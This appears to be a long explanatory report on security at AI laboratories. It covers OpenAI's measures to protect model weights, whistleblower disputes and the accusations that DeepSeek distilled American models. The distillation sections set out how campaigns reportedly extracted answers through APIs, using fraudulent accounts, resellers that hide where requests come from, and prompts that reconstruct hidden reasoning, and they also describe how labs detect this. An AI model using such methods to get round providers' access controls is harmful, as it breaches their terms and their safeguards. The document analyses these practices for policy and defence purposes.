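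Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would build AGI responsibly. The exit agreement it asked him to sign included a non-disparagement clause that would have barred him from criticising the company. If he refused, he would lose his vested equity within 60 days. He refused anyway. OpenAI promised to change its policies after the terms became public.

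Aschenbrenner turned down shares worth close to $1 million rather than sign. Unlike Kokotajlo, who stood to lose pay for work he had already done, Aschenbrenner had not reached his vesting cliff, so the shares were not yet his. The offer was therefore closer to ordinary severance, which gives a departing employee something extra for accepting conditions.

A non-disparagement clause also does little for security. It can forbid a former employee to criticise the company using only public information, and it does not stop a spy, who has no wish to criticise OpenAI in public. OpenAI could drop such clauses, unlike its confidentiality rules, without making its secrets easier to steal.

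On 4 June 2024, the day Patel published his interview, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies released an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

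The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to support open discussion of it, while protecting trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Such a system would let an employee send directors a memo like Aschenbrenner's without giving a name or making technical secrets public.

Their last, more contentious request was that companies not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks if the other routes failed. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that this would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings, so they would know less about the risks they were supposed to watch.

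The signatories had tried to limit this risk by asking staff to use the anonymous system first, once it existed, and to avoid unnecessary disclosures. But an employee would still have to decide when the system had failed and how much to publish. Even an honest employee could misjudge this and, while warning about a danger, reveal a training method that rivals could use.

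## OpenAI's security programme in 2024

OpenAI published the security proposals in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* on 3 May 2024, a month after it dismissed Aschenbrenner. They could not have been a response to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, or to the bad publicity about the 2023 break-in, which The New York Times revealed in July 2024. The break-in itself and Aschenbrenner's memo may have influenced the proposals, but OpenAI mentioned neither.

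### Six proposals

OpenAI began with the problem that model weights are useful only while they are running on computers that customers or researchers can reach, and that a company has to decrypt them to run them. The owners of some other valuable files can avoid this problem. For example, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their master keys on a computer with no internet connection, and can even split a key into pieces so that several people have to come together to use it.

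OpenAI proposed six measures. The most ambitious was to build encryption into the chips that run AI models. It also called for stronger barriers between AI systems and outside networks, and between customers who share a cloud provider. OpenAI's research computers run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI wanted to prevent unauthorised cloud engineers and data centre technicians, and anyone who bribed them or stole their passwords, from accessing model weights.

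OpenAI favoured data centre rules that require two people to be present for sensitive work and ban devices that can store data. It was also interested in remote switches that could cut off a data centre or wipe its data during a break-in. It also proposed security audits designed for AI companies, the use of AI to detect attacks, and research into ways of defeating these defences. OpenAI said it was already using its models to analyse security records. Most of the other measures would need work by chip makers and cloud providers as well as OpenAI.

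### Weights that only a verified GPU can unlock

Even if a company encrypts a model's weights on disk, an intruder who controls the computer can wait until the model runs and copy them from memory. Confidential computing addresses this by having the hardware protect data while a program is using it. OpenAI wanted to extend it to GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI.

The process starts in the factory, where the chip maker builds a secret key into each GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, no software can read this key. To run a model whose weights OpenAI has encrypted, a server with such a GPU would first set up a confidential virtual machine, a software-based computer isolated from the rest of the server. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so even the server's administrator cannot read it.

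The GPU and the main processor then produce signed reports on their software and settings, a step called attestation. A checking service verifies that the signatures come from genuine chips and compares the reports with a list of approved versions. Tampered software will not match the list, so the weights stay encrypted. If both checks pass, a separate service releases the decryption key to the virtual machine, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains. The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on temporary keys, which they use to encrypt the weights in transit between them.

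OpenAI hoped to eventually encrypt model weights for particular GPUs, so that only chips belonging to authorised owners could decrypt them. A thief who copied the files would then be unable to run the model, even on identical chips.

This would protect the weights from someone who broke into the storage system or worked for the cloud provider. It would be much less useful against an attacker who took over the approved program, because that program has to be able to use the weights. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the weights must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory, and that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too.

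OpenAI acknowledged that the technology was "still nascent". NVIDIA's H100 chips, the first to offer it on a large scale, did not protect the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). To keep data secure, GPUs working on the same model had to send it through the main processor. This was a serious drawback for OpenAI, whose largest models do not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links.

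The newer chips have also made it easier to measure how much the protection slows work down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. Sending one instruction to the GPU took about 16 microseconds with the protection on, because the instruction had to pass through an encrypted channel, and 3.5 with it off. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions and sending them all at once cut the slowdown to 4 per cent.

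With real models and well-configured software, the protection reduced the number of requests the machine could answer per second by only 1 to 3 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports a similar figure. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, roughly as if one of the eight were missing, because GPUs constantly exchange results during training and have to encrypt them. The test did not cover training across many machines, which is how companies build their leading models. Confidential computing therefore now takes little computing power from a company answering customers' questions, but it could still take a noticeable share from researchers.

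OpenAI had also warned that the equivalent technology for ordinary processors had a history of vulnerabilities and that nobody should expect the GPU version to be flawless. In 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an attack on the GPU version that requires physical access to the server, SecurityWeek reported. A company that relies on these chips must also trust NVIDIA, which keeps much of the design secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how the system works from patents, the published parts of its software and the messages between its components.

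### How OpenAI protected its research computers

On 5 June 2024, a month after publishing its proposals, OpenAI described the defences it already had in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. The paper covers the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI considered unreleased weights the most important thing to protect on these machines, and also wanted to protect algorithmic secrets.

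OpenAI uses Entra ID, a Microsoft identity service, to verify the identity of everyone who logs in to these computers. The service can detect unusual logins and ask for further proof of identity.

Researchers' programs run under Kubernetes, a system that distributes work across many machines. It puts each program in a container, a package holding the program and the files it needs. OpenAI sets rules for what each person and program can do, and Kubernetes can block a container that requests more access than those rules allow. For some riskier tasks, the company adds gVisor, software that further isolates a container from the machine it runs on. The network blocks outgoing connections except to approved addresses.

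OpenAI keeps passwords and other credentials in a separate store, where only authorised people and programs can retrieve them. That gives programmers less reason to leave passwords in their code.

OpenAI built its own tool, AccessManager, to control who can use which resources. It sends each request to the people OpenAI has put in charge of that resource. For the storage that holds model weights, more than one person must approve access, which expires after a set period unless renewed. This prevents employees from granting themselves access and stops old permissions from accumulating as people change projects.

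OpenAI also guards the automated system that tests and deploys changes to its infrastructure. An attacker who controlled that system might be able to switch off other defences. OpenAI therefore limits who can use it and requires more than one person to approve a change.

The weights have some extra protection. Researchers' programs reach them through a private connection, which reduces their exposure to the internet. OpenAI also has systems for detecting theft, but it withheld the details to avoid helping attackers evade detection.

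### One request for access

OpenAI describes its access process in enough detail to follow a hypothetical request, though it has not published a real one. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new training method improves an unreleased model. She signs in, Entra ID detects nothing unusual about the login, and she connects to the research network, but her account cannot yet open the model's weights.

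An OpenAI employee who needs a model's weights searches for them in AccessManager, where GPT-4 suggests a role that would let her read them. She checks that the role covers only that model and submits the request. OpenAI added these suggestions because people who do not know which permission they need tend to ask for a broad one.

The approvers now have to decide whether her experiment requires the weights or whether she could send the model questions and study its answers instead. She explains that she has to change the weights to test her method, and they give her access for two weeks. Kubernetes starts her experiment in a container, which gets the credentials it needs from the secret store and reads the weights over the private connection. Her access ends after the two weeks even if she forgets about it.

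If a hacker steals a researcher's account before she gets approval or after it expires, he cannot open the model weights unless he persuades the approvers to grant access. During the two weeks her approval lasts, he may be able to read them, but he still has to get a very large file past the network restrictions and OpenAI's detection systems. A dishonest researcher with approval would have the same difficulty getting the file out.

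The approval system also takes up researchers' time, because a researcher has to wait for an answer and her approvers have to stop their own work to give one. Approvers who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought. OpenAI has not said how long approval usually takes or how often requests are refused. It has said that research sometimes requires exceptions to its security rules, which it allows if other safeguards make up for them. Exceptions are sensible when a rule would stop important work, but each one needs checking, because an attacker may find it easier to use an exception than to defeat the rule.

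These controls would not necessarily have stopped the 2023 intruder, because they protect the research computers and not the staff's messages.

### What OpenAI had built and what it wanted

The May and June posts both concern protecting model weights, but most of the May post is about technology that OpenAI wanted the industry to develop, while the June post mainly describes the systems OpenAI had at the time. The table also includes a measure that the company announced in September.

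| Measure | Status in 2024, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Approval by several people for access to weights | In use |
| Permissions that expire | In use for sensitive resources |
| Private connections to the storage holding weights | In use |
| Simulated attacks on the research systems | In use, with internal and outside testers |
| Weights that only verified GPUs can decrypt | Proposed |
| Remote switches to isolate or wipe a data centre | Proposed for research |
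| Security standards specific to AI | Under development |
| Wider separation of information inside the company | In progress by September |

Almost all the evidence about which security measures OpenAI used comes from the company itself. It said a leading security consultancy had tried to break into its research systems, but it did not name the firm or publish the results. Outsiders therefore do not know how well the measures worked.

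Some of these defences have lasted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to meet Californian and European legal requirements, lists approval by several people and restrictions on outgoing connections. It also says that OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit. It does not mention encrypting them while a model is running, which was the purpose of the GPU proposal, but OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

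In a policy on building AI infrastructure with other countries, OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security", which could mean several technologies. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a version of confidential computing, now offered to AI laboratories, for machines that they control and the data centre's owner cannot access. This is close to what OpenAI asked for in 2024, but OpenAI has not confirmed in any of these documents that it uses the technology for its own weights.

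### New people and a new committee

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. The committee could recommend changes to the full board. According to OpenAI (2024), its members included Altman and Matt Knight, the head of security. Their knowledge would have been useful, but they were also helping to judge security they were responsible for.

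Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board and the committee in June. He had run the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He therefore knew a great deal about how a state might try to steal model weights. When it announced his appointment, OpenAI (2024) mentioned the need to protect its weights and supercomputers.

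The same background made others suspicious. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). He was questioning whether the public could trust OpenAI with a former NSA director on its board, not whether Nakasone could help keep foreign spies out. OpenAI has to consider both public trust and protection from spies because it holds the private conversations of millions of people.

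The committee finished its review in September. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent body of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Nakasone stayed on, along with the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman left the committee, as Morris noted in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024).

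The committee and the full board could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This power does less to prevent theft than the committee's oversight of security during development, since a spy can steal a model's weights before its release. OpenAI also said committee members would hear regularly from the security team. This gave the board a way to learn about security without relying on a researcher like Aschenbrenner to send directors a memo, although it gave other employees no new way to reach them.

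OpenAI also said in the September announcement that it was working on "expanded internal information segmentation", a measure closer to the weakness behind the 2023 break-in. This means dividing up information so that fewer employees can see each part. The company was already restricting information about o1, its new reasoning model, to staff admitted to the project. It also planned to hire more people to watch for attacks around the clock. OpenAI published these plans four months before DeepSeek released R1, so the later restrictions on staff cannot have been purely a reaction to DeepSeek.

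In October OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir, a data analysis company that works for governments and businesses. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that he had spent more than ten years in senior security jobs there, including over six as chief information security officer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reported that he would share that title at OpenAI with Knight, whom the company had promoted in September. According to Storyboard18 (2026), Knight joined in 2020 as OpenAI's first security employee and announced his departure in January 2026.

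### Outside testing and larger rewards

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI (2025) said it had invested significantly in protecting unreleased weights from insiders. It referred readers to the June 2024 post for details of its defences. It gave a fuller update on 26 March in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

OpenAI had hired the security firm SpecterOps to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The year before, it had described tests of the research environment, which would not necessarily have found a weakness like the one in 2023. Tests of the corporate systems are more likely to find one, because staff usually communicate there. OpenAI described the testing as continuous, which is useful at a company that often changes its software and hires new people. It did not publish what SpecterOps found.

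The company was also becoming more willing to tell others about attacks. In September 2024 it was considering an organisation through which AI companies could share information about threats. In March 2025 it said it had told other AI laboratories about the methods used in a recent phishing campaign, in which attackers sent deceptive emails to its employees. There was no public sign that it had warned other laboratories after the 2023 break-in.

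OpenAI also raised the top reward in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, from $20,000 to $100,000. The maximum applied only to exceptional discoveries of critical flaws. A larger reward can persuade a skilled researcher to spend weeks examining OpenAI's systems instead of another company's, but it is unlikely to win over someone who already plans to sell a flaw to a foreign intelligence agency.

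## The distillation accusation against DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the investment firm High-Flyer, released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. R1 appeared to rival OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million, a small fraction of what American laboratories spend, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. The defences OpenAI described in 2024 could not have prevented such training, because they protect the weights and code inside the company, and distillation requires only the text that OpenAI sells to customers.

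### How a student model learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its output the student. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) traces distillation to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for recognising images and speech. Helen Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

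A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A company that owns the teacher can record all these probabilities and train the student to reproduce them. The training reduces a number called the loss, which gets smaller as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log q_t(v)$$

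Here *p* is the teacher's probability for token *v* at position *t* in the text, and *q* is the student's probability for the same token.

If the teacher gives "big" a probability of 60 per cent, "large" 30 per cent and "huge" 10 per cent at some position in a sentence, the loss there is lowest when the student gives the same percentages. From this one position, the student learns that "large" was also a reasonable choice and that "huge" was a less likely one.

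A customer usually sees only the finished text. He knows that the teacher wrote "big", but not how close it came to writing "large". He can still train a student, using a simpler loss:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t}\log q_t(y_t)$$

In this version, *y* is the token that the teacher wrote. Training makes that token more likely but gives the student no direct information about the alternatives. If the copier could sample the next token many times at the same point in the same text, the average of this loss would approach the first loss. In practice, he usually gets only one sample at each point, so he needs more text to learn the same thing.

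The copier first collects questions, preferably ones with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. He writes a program that sends them to the teacher through its application programming interface (API), the connection that companies sell to software developers. He throws away the wrong answers and trains his own model on the rest. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the copier can also ask the teacher to grade the student's work and use the grades as a training signal.

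A set of training examples can be quite small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters article published by NDTV, recounts the project. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a developer could keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

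But distillation cannot copy a whole model. The Shanghai team started with a capable model that Alibaba had trained. Toner describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip some stages of development, mainly by supplying training data. A company still needs chips, engineers and a base model, either its own or one that somebody else has made public.

### What a campaign would cost

Suppose someone copying o1 buys 800,000 of its answers, each 8,000 tokens long, for a total of 6.4 billion tokens. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it charged $60 per million output tokens and $15 per million input tokens. At those prices, the answers would cost $384,000, and 800,000 questions of 200 tokens each would add only $2,400.

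OpenAI hides most of o1's reasoning but charges for it as output, so the copier would pay for text he couldn't see. If 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens in each answer were hidden reasoning, he would receive 800 million tokens of visible text at an effective price of $480 per million. That is still cheap compared with hiring people to write 800,000 worked solutions.

DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 2,300 times as many as the copier would buy. The $384,000 price alone would not deter a serious competitor, but that money and an OpenAI account would not be enough to build a leading model.

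### The accusation of January 2025

Within days of R1's release, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had used distillation to help train the model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading U.S. AI companies". This statement accused a group of companies and did not establish how DeepSeek had made R1.

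The most specific allegation came from Microsoft. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, went further, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the account records, the number of requests or the answers the accounts received. Large downloads by people connected with DeepSeek would be good grounds for suspicion, but they would not show what DeepSeek did with the data. A company might also collect a competitor's answers to compare them with its own model's. An investigator would probably need DeepSeek's training files, or testimony from someone who had worked on them, to prove that R1 was trained on the downloads.

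### What DeepSeek has said about its training

DeepSeek credits R1's reasoning to a different method. In September 2025 its researchers Guo, Yang and colleagues published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* in the journal *Nature*. They describe how they first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct final answers, without showing it examples of good reasoning.

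The method compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. The right answer scores 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. DeepSeek subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43. The right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A program can check the answers, so this process does not need a teacher model.

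During this training, R1-Zero's score on a demanding American mathematics competition for school pupils rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The improvement is good evidence that DeepSeek had a working method of its own. It also helps explain how the company could have built a reasoning model while OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from customers.

But R1-Zero was built on an existing model, V3-Base. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), addresses that model's training data. DeepSeek said it had used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3-Base might therefore have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denied intentionally including synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of V3-Base's training.

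That is a plausible explanation, since people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years. It also partly supports OpenAI's point. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematical and programming text, which helped it produce reasonable attempts at a problem. Reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. If some of that text came from OpenAI's models, those models contributed to R1 even if nobody at DeepSeek downloaded it from OpenAI.

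The denial about the base model also does not cover the later stages of training. DeepSeek trained R1 separately from R1-Zero, starting from the same base model. It first used thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then reinforcement learning and more training on reasoning and other tasks. In correspondence with the journal's referees, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This denial addresses the accusation more directly, but it does not rule out the use of OpenAI's answers for tasks such as writing or general conversation. Outsiders cannot check either denial without the training data, because the weights DeepSeek published do not record where R1's knowledge came from.

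### OpenAI's memo and the American government's response

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI took the accusation to Congress in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories, Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times.

The memo was more detailed than OpenAI's statements of the previous year. In it, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, reaching the models through intermediaries that concealed where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News International. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

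This evidence mostly concerns what DeepSeek did after R1. OpenAI described its findings as "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, in a passage quoted by Defense One (2026). DeepSeek could have developed R1 largely as its researchers described and then used American models to train a successor. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, did not make this distinction when he said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

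The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it had used data attached to the requests to trace some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. According to Just Security, the DeepSeek accounts focused on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, which DeepSeek could use in reinforcement learning. The accusation supports OpenAI's description of DeepSeek's methods, but it comes from another competitor and concerns a different model.

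The White House responded on 23 April with a memo to government departments. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, but he did not name any companies. He promised that the government would help American companies detect the practice and look for ways to punish those responsible, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would require the government to list offenders publicly and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

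Kratsios also wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. But he was concerned that they could look comparable on selected tests while costing far less, and that their makers could remove the original's safety measures.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since late 2024 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They said Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus by the middle of 2026, roughly the scale of the invented campaign above.

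If DeepSeek was already distilling OpenAI's models in late 2024, it could have used the answers to train R1, which was released in January 2025. That timing fits Microsoft's earlier observation. But the agencies did not publish the underlying records, so the public still has to rely on their judgement.

They also criticised DeepSeek's best-known figure, a training cost of $5.6 million, for leaving out the cost of data obtained through malicious distillation. That is a fair criticism if the distillation took place, but the omitted cost need not be large. The hypothetical campaign would add about 7 per cent. DeepSeek had itself said that the figure, which was for V3, covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The greater saving would come from DeepSeek not having to produce equally good training data itself.

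The agencies wrote that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of ordering them. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek again did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

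### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, basing this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, in a passage quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The scale shows that the companies valued the answers, but not how much worse their models would have been without them.

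Reuters found the same disagreement when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents in November 2026. The documents showed that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

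Toner told senators that distillation clearly helped Chinese companies, but was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow American ones so closely. She also warned that a narrow focus on distillation could distract from break-ins and dishonest insiders.

Sokhansanj compares the sizes of the campaigns that Anthropic detected. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models. If the amount of distillation determined a model's quality, DeepSeek should have been well behind the other two. The comparison is suggestive, but it includes only the exchanges that Anthropic caught and leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI. A small set of well-chosen answers can also improve a model more than a large set of ordinary ones.

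A better test would train two copies of the same base model, one with answers from American models and one without, and compare them. Sokhansanj suggests that an American government institute investigate how much distillation improves dangerous capabilities. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the originals is easier to support than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. R1-Zero's results show that at least one of the accused companies could make large improvements by other means.

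### Defending a product that customers can use

OpenAI deliberately sends its models' answers to users, so it cannot prevent distillation by vetting its staff, locking its offices or blocking its research computers' outgoing connections. It has to make the answers less useful for training or stop people who want them for that purpose from getting them.

Hiding o1's reasoning makes its outputs less useful for training another model. A student model trained only on correct answers to hard problems does not learn how to find them, whereas training on the full reasoning can also teach it when to check a step or try a different approach. OpenAI therefore gives customers a summary of the reasoning instead.

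According to the agencies, some distillers try to get around this by letting a model answer first and then prompting it to describe how it might have reached the answer. This reconstruction may differ from the model's original reasoning but can still be useful for training. Sokhansanj, writing two months before the advisory, saw no evidence that distillers were getting complete hidden reasoning or the teacher's full probabilities.

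In April 2025 OpenAI also began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its most advanced models through the API. This makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts, but it is less effective against a verified customer who resells access. OpenAI told the House committee that it had found networks of unauthorised resellers. The agencies described a grey market of such intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests from countries where the American companies do not offer their services.

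Once an account is open, OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to detect whether the customer is scoring the models' responses, trying to extract reasoning or generating large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). All three can have innocent explanations. For example, a university researcher may score thousands of responses to study errors, and a business may generate artificial customer records to test its software.

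Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would achieve little. The company has to recognise that many accounts belong together, for example because they send similar questions or share technical details. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though he thought laboratories could help by sharing information.

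Companies can ban suspicious accounts, but Just Security reports that when Anthropic did so, the operators replaced them within hours. It also reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated requests. OpenAI acknowledged in its February memo that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it. Bans still raise the copier's costs and interrupt his work, but he keeps the answers he has already collected.

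The agencies also recommended that companies watch for customers who use far more than is normal for their subscription. This would help against Chinese companies that, according to the advisory, bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. A flat monthly fee can make each answer much cheaper than it would be at the API prices in the example above.

Their most contentious suggestion was to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Distillers who didn't notice would have no reason to open another account, as they would after a ban, and may damage their own models by training on the answers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That could be serious if they were using the model to check medical information or write software. A ban is crude, but customers can at least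 see it and appeal.

### Common practice, broken terms and uncertain law

DeepSeek's defenders can point out that American companies distil one another's models too. Elon Musk, who owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, testified at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least to some extent. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", as Sokhansanj reports. His testimony makes it harder for OpenAI to present distillation itself as unusual misconduct by Chinese companies.

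China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. But it matters whether a model's developer gave permission. DeepSeek published R1 for others to download and build on, while OpenAI sells access under terms that restrict customers from using its output to develop competing models. If DeepSeek's employees disguised their requests, as OpenAI alleges, they probably knew that OpenAI would not have given permission.

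However, breaking a company's terms is usually a matter of contract, and distillation fits poorly under the laws against theft. Copyright does not help OpenAI much, because American law does not treat an AI system as an author and the student model does not copy the teacher's code. A trade secret must be something its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but OpenAI gives its models' ordinary answers to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts the laboratories have described. Toner is more open to such a claim where distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

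The law against computer fraud may be more useful. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a person does not violate it merely by having an improper purpose for using information he is allowed to see. That would protect a customer who trains a model on answers from his own account. Someone who opens accounts under false names after OpenAI has banned him is in a weaker position, because he is getting around a barrier to access. But American prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants in China to court, which is one reason Just Security recommends trade restrictions and sanctions instead.

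American AI companies, including OpenAI, trained their models on text from the internet, often without asking the writers and sometimes perhaps in breach of the websites' terms. Publishers and authors have sued over this. A company that defends training on other people's writing without permission cannot easily argue that training on its models' output is theft.

Just Security replies that the two cases differ because the distillers used fraudulent accounts and because Chinese companies may pass the resulting capabilities to the military. The point about accounts is a good one, but it applies to how the distillers got the answers, not to their training on them. The military argument concerns the American government's interests, which do not depend on whether OpenAI treated writers fairly. It gives Washington a reason to restrict access to American models but does not strengthen OpenAI's claim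 to own its models' output.

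## Project tents, staff vetting and fingerprint locks

OpenAI tightened control over its staff, although this could not stop distillation. On 8 July 2025 the Financial Times described limits on who could see sensitive work, closer vetting of employees, fingerprint scanners in the offices, offline computers and blocked internet connections. Nearly all later coverage of these measures repeats that article, which, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), relied on several unnamed people close to the company.

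Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, describes security airlocks like those in an industrial cleanroom. SiliconANGLE mentions only "air-gapped" infrastructure, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks, so Wilkins may have misread the term.

OpenAI confirmed very little. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The company also said no particular incident had prompted the changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

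That statement fits the dates. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the changes began in the summer of 2024 and that DeepSeek's R1 only sped them up. R1 showed how closely a Chinese company could follow OpenAI, which raised the value of the methods that only OpenAI still had.

Wilkins suggests other motives, including a $200 million defence contract and Meta's attempts to hire OpenAI's researchers, reportedly with signing bonuses of up to nine figures. Both date from the weeks before the article, so they cannot explain measures that began in 2024. But Meta's offers gave OpenAI a good reason to keep the measures, because researchers who know about fewer projects take less to a competitor.

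### The Strawberry tent

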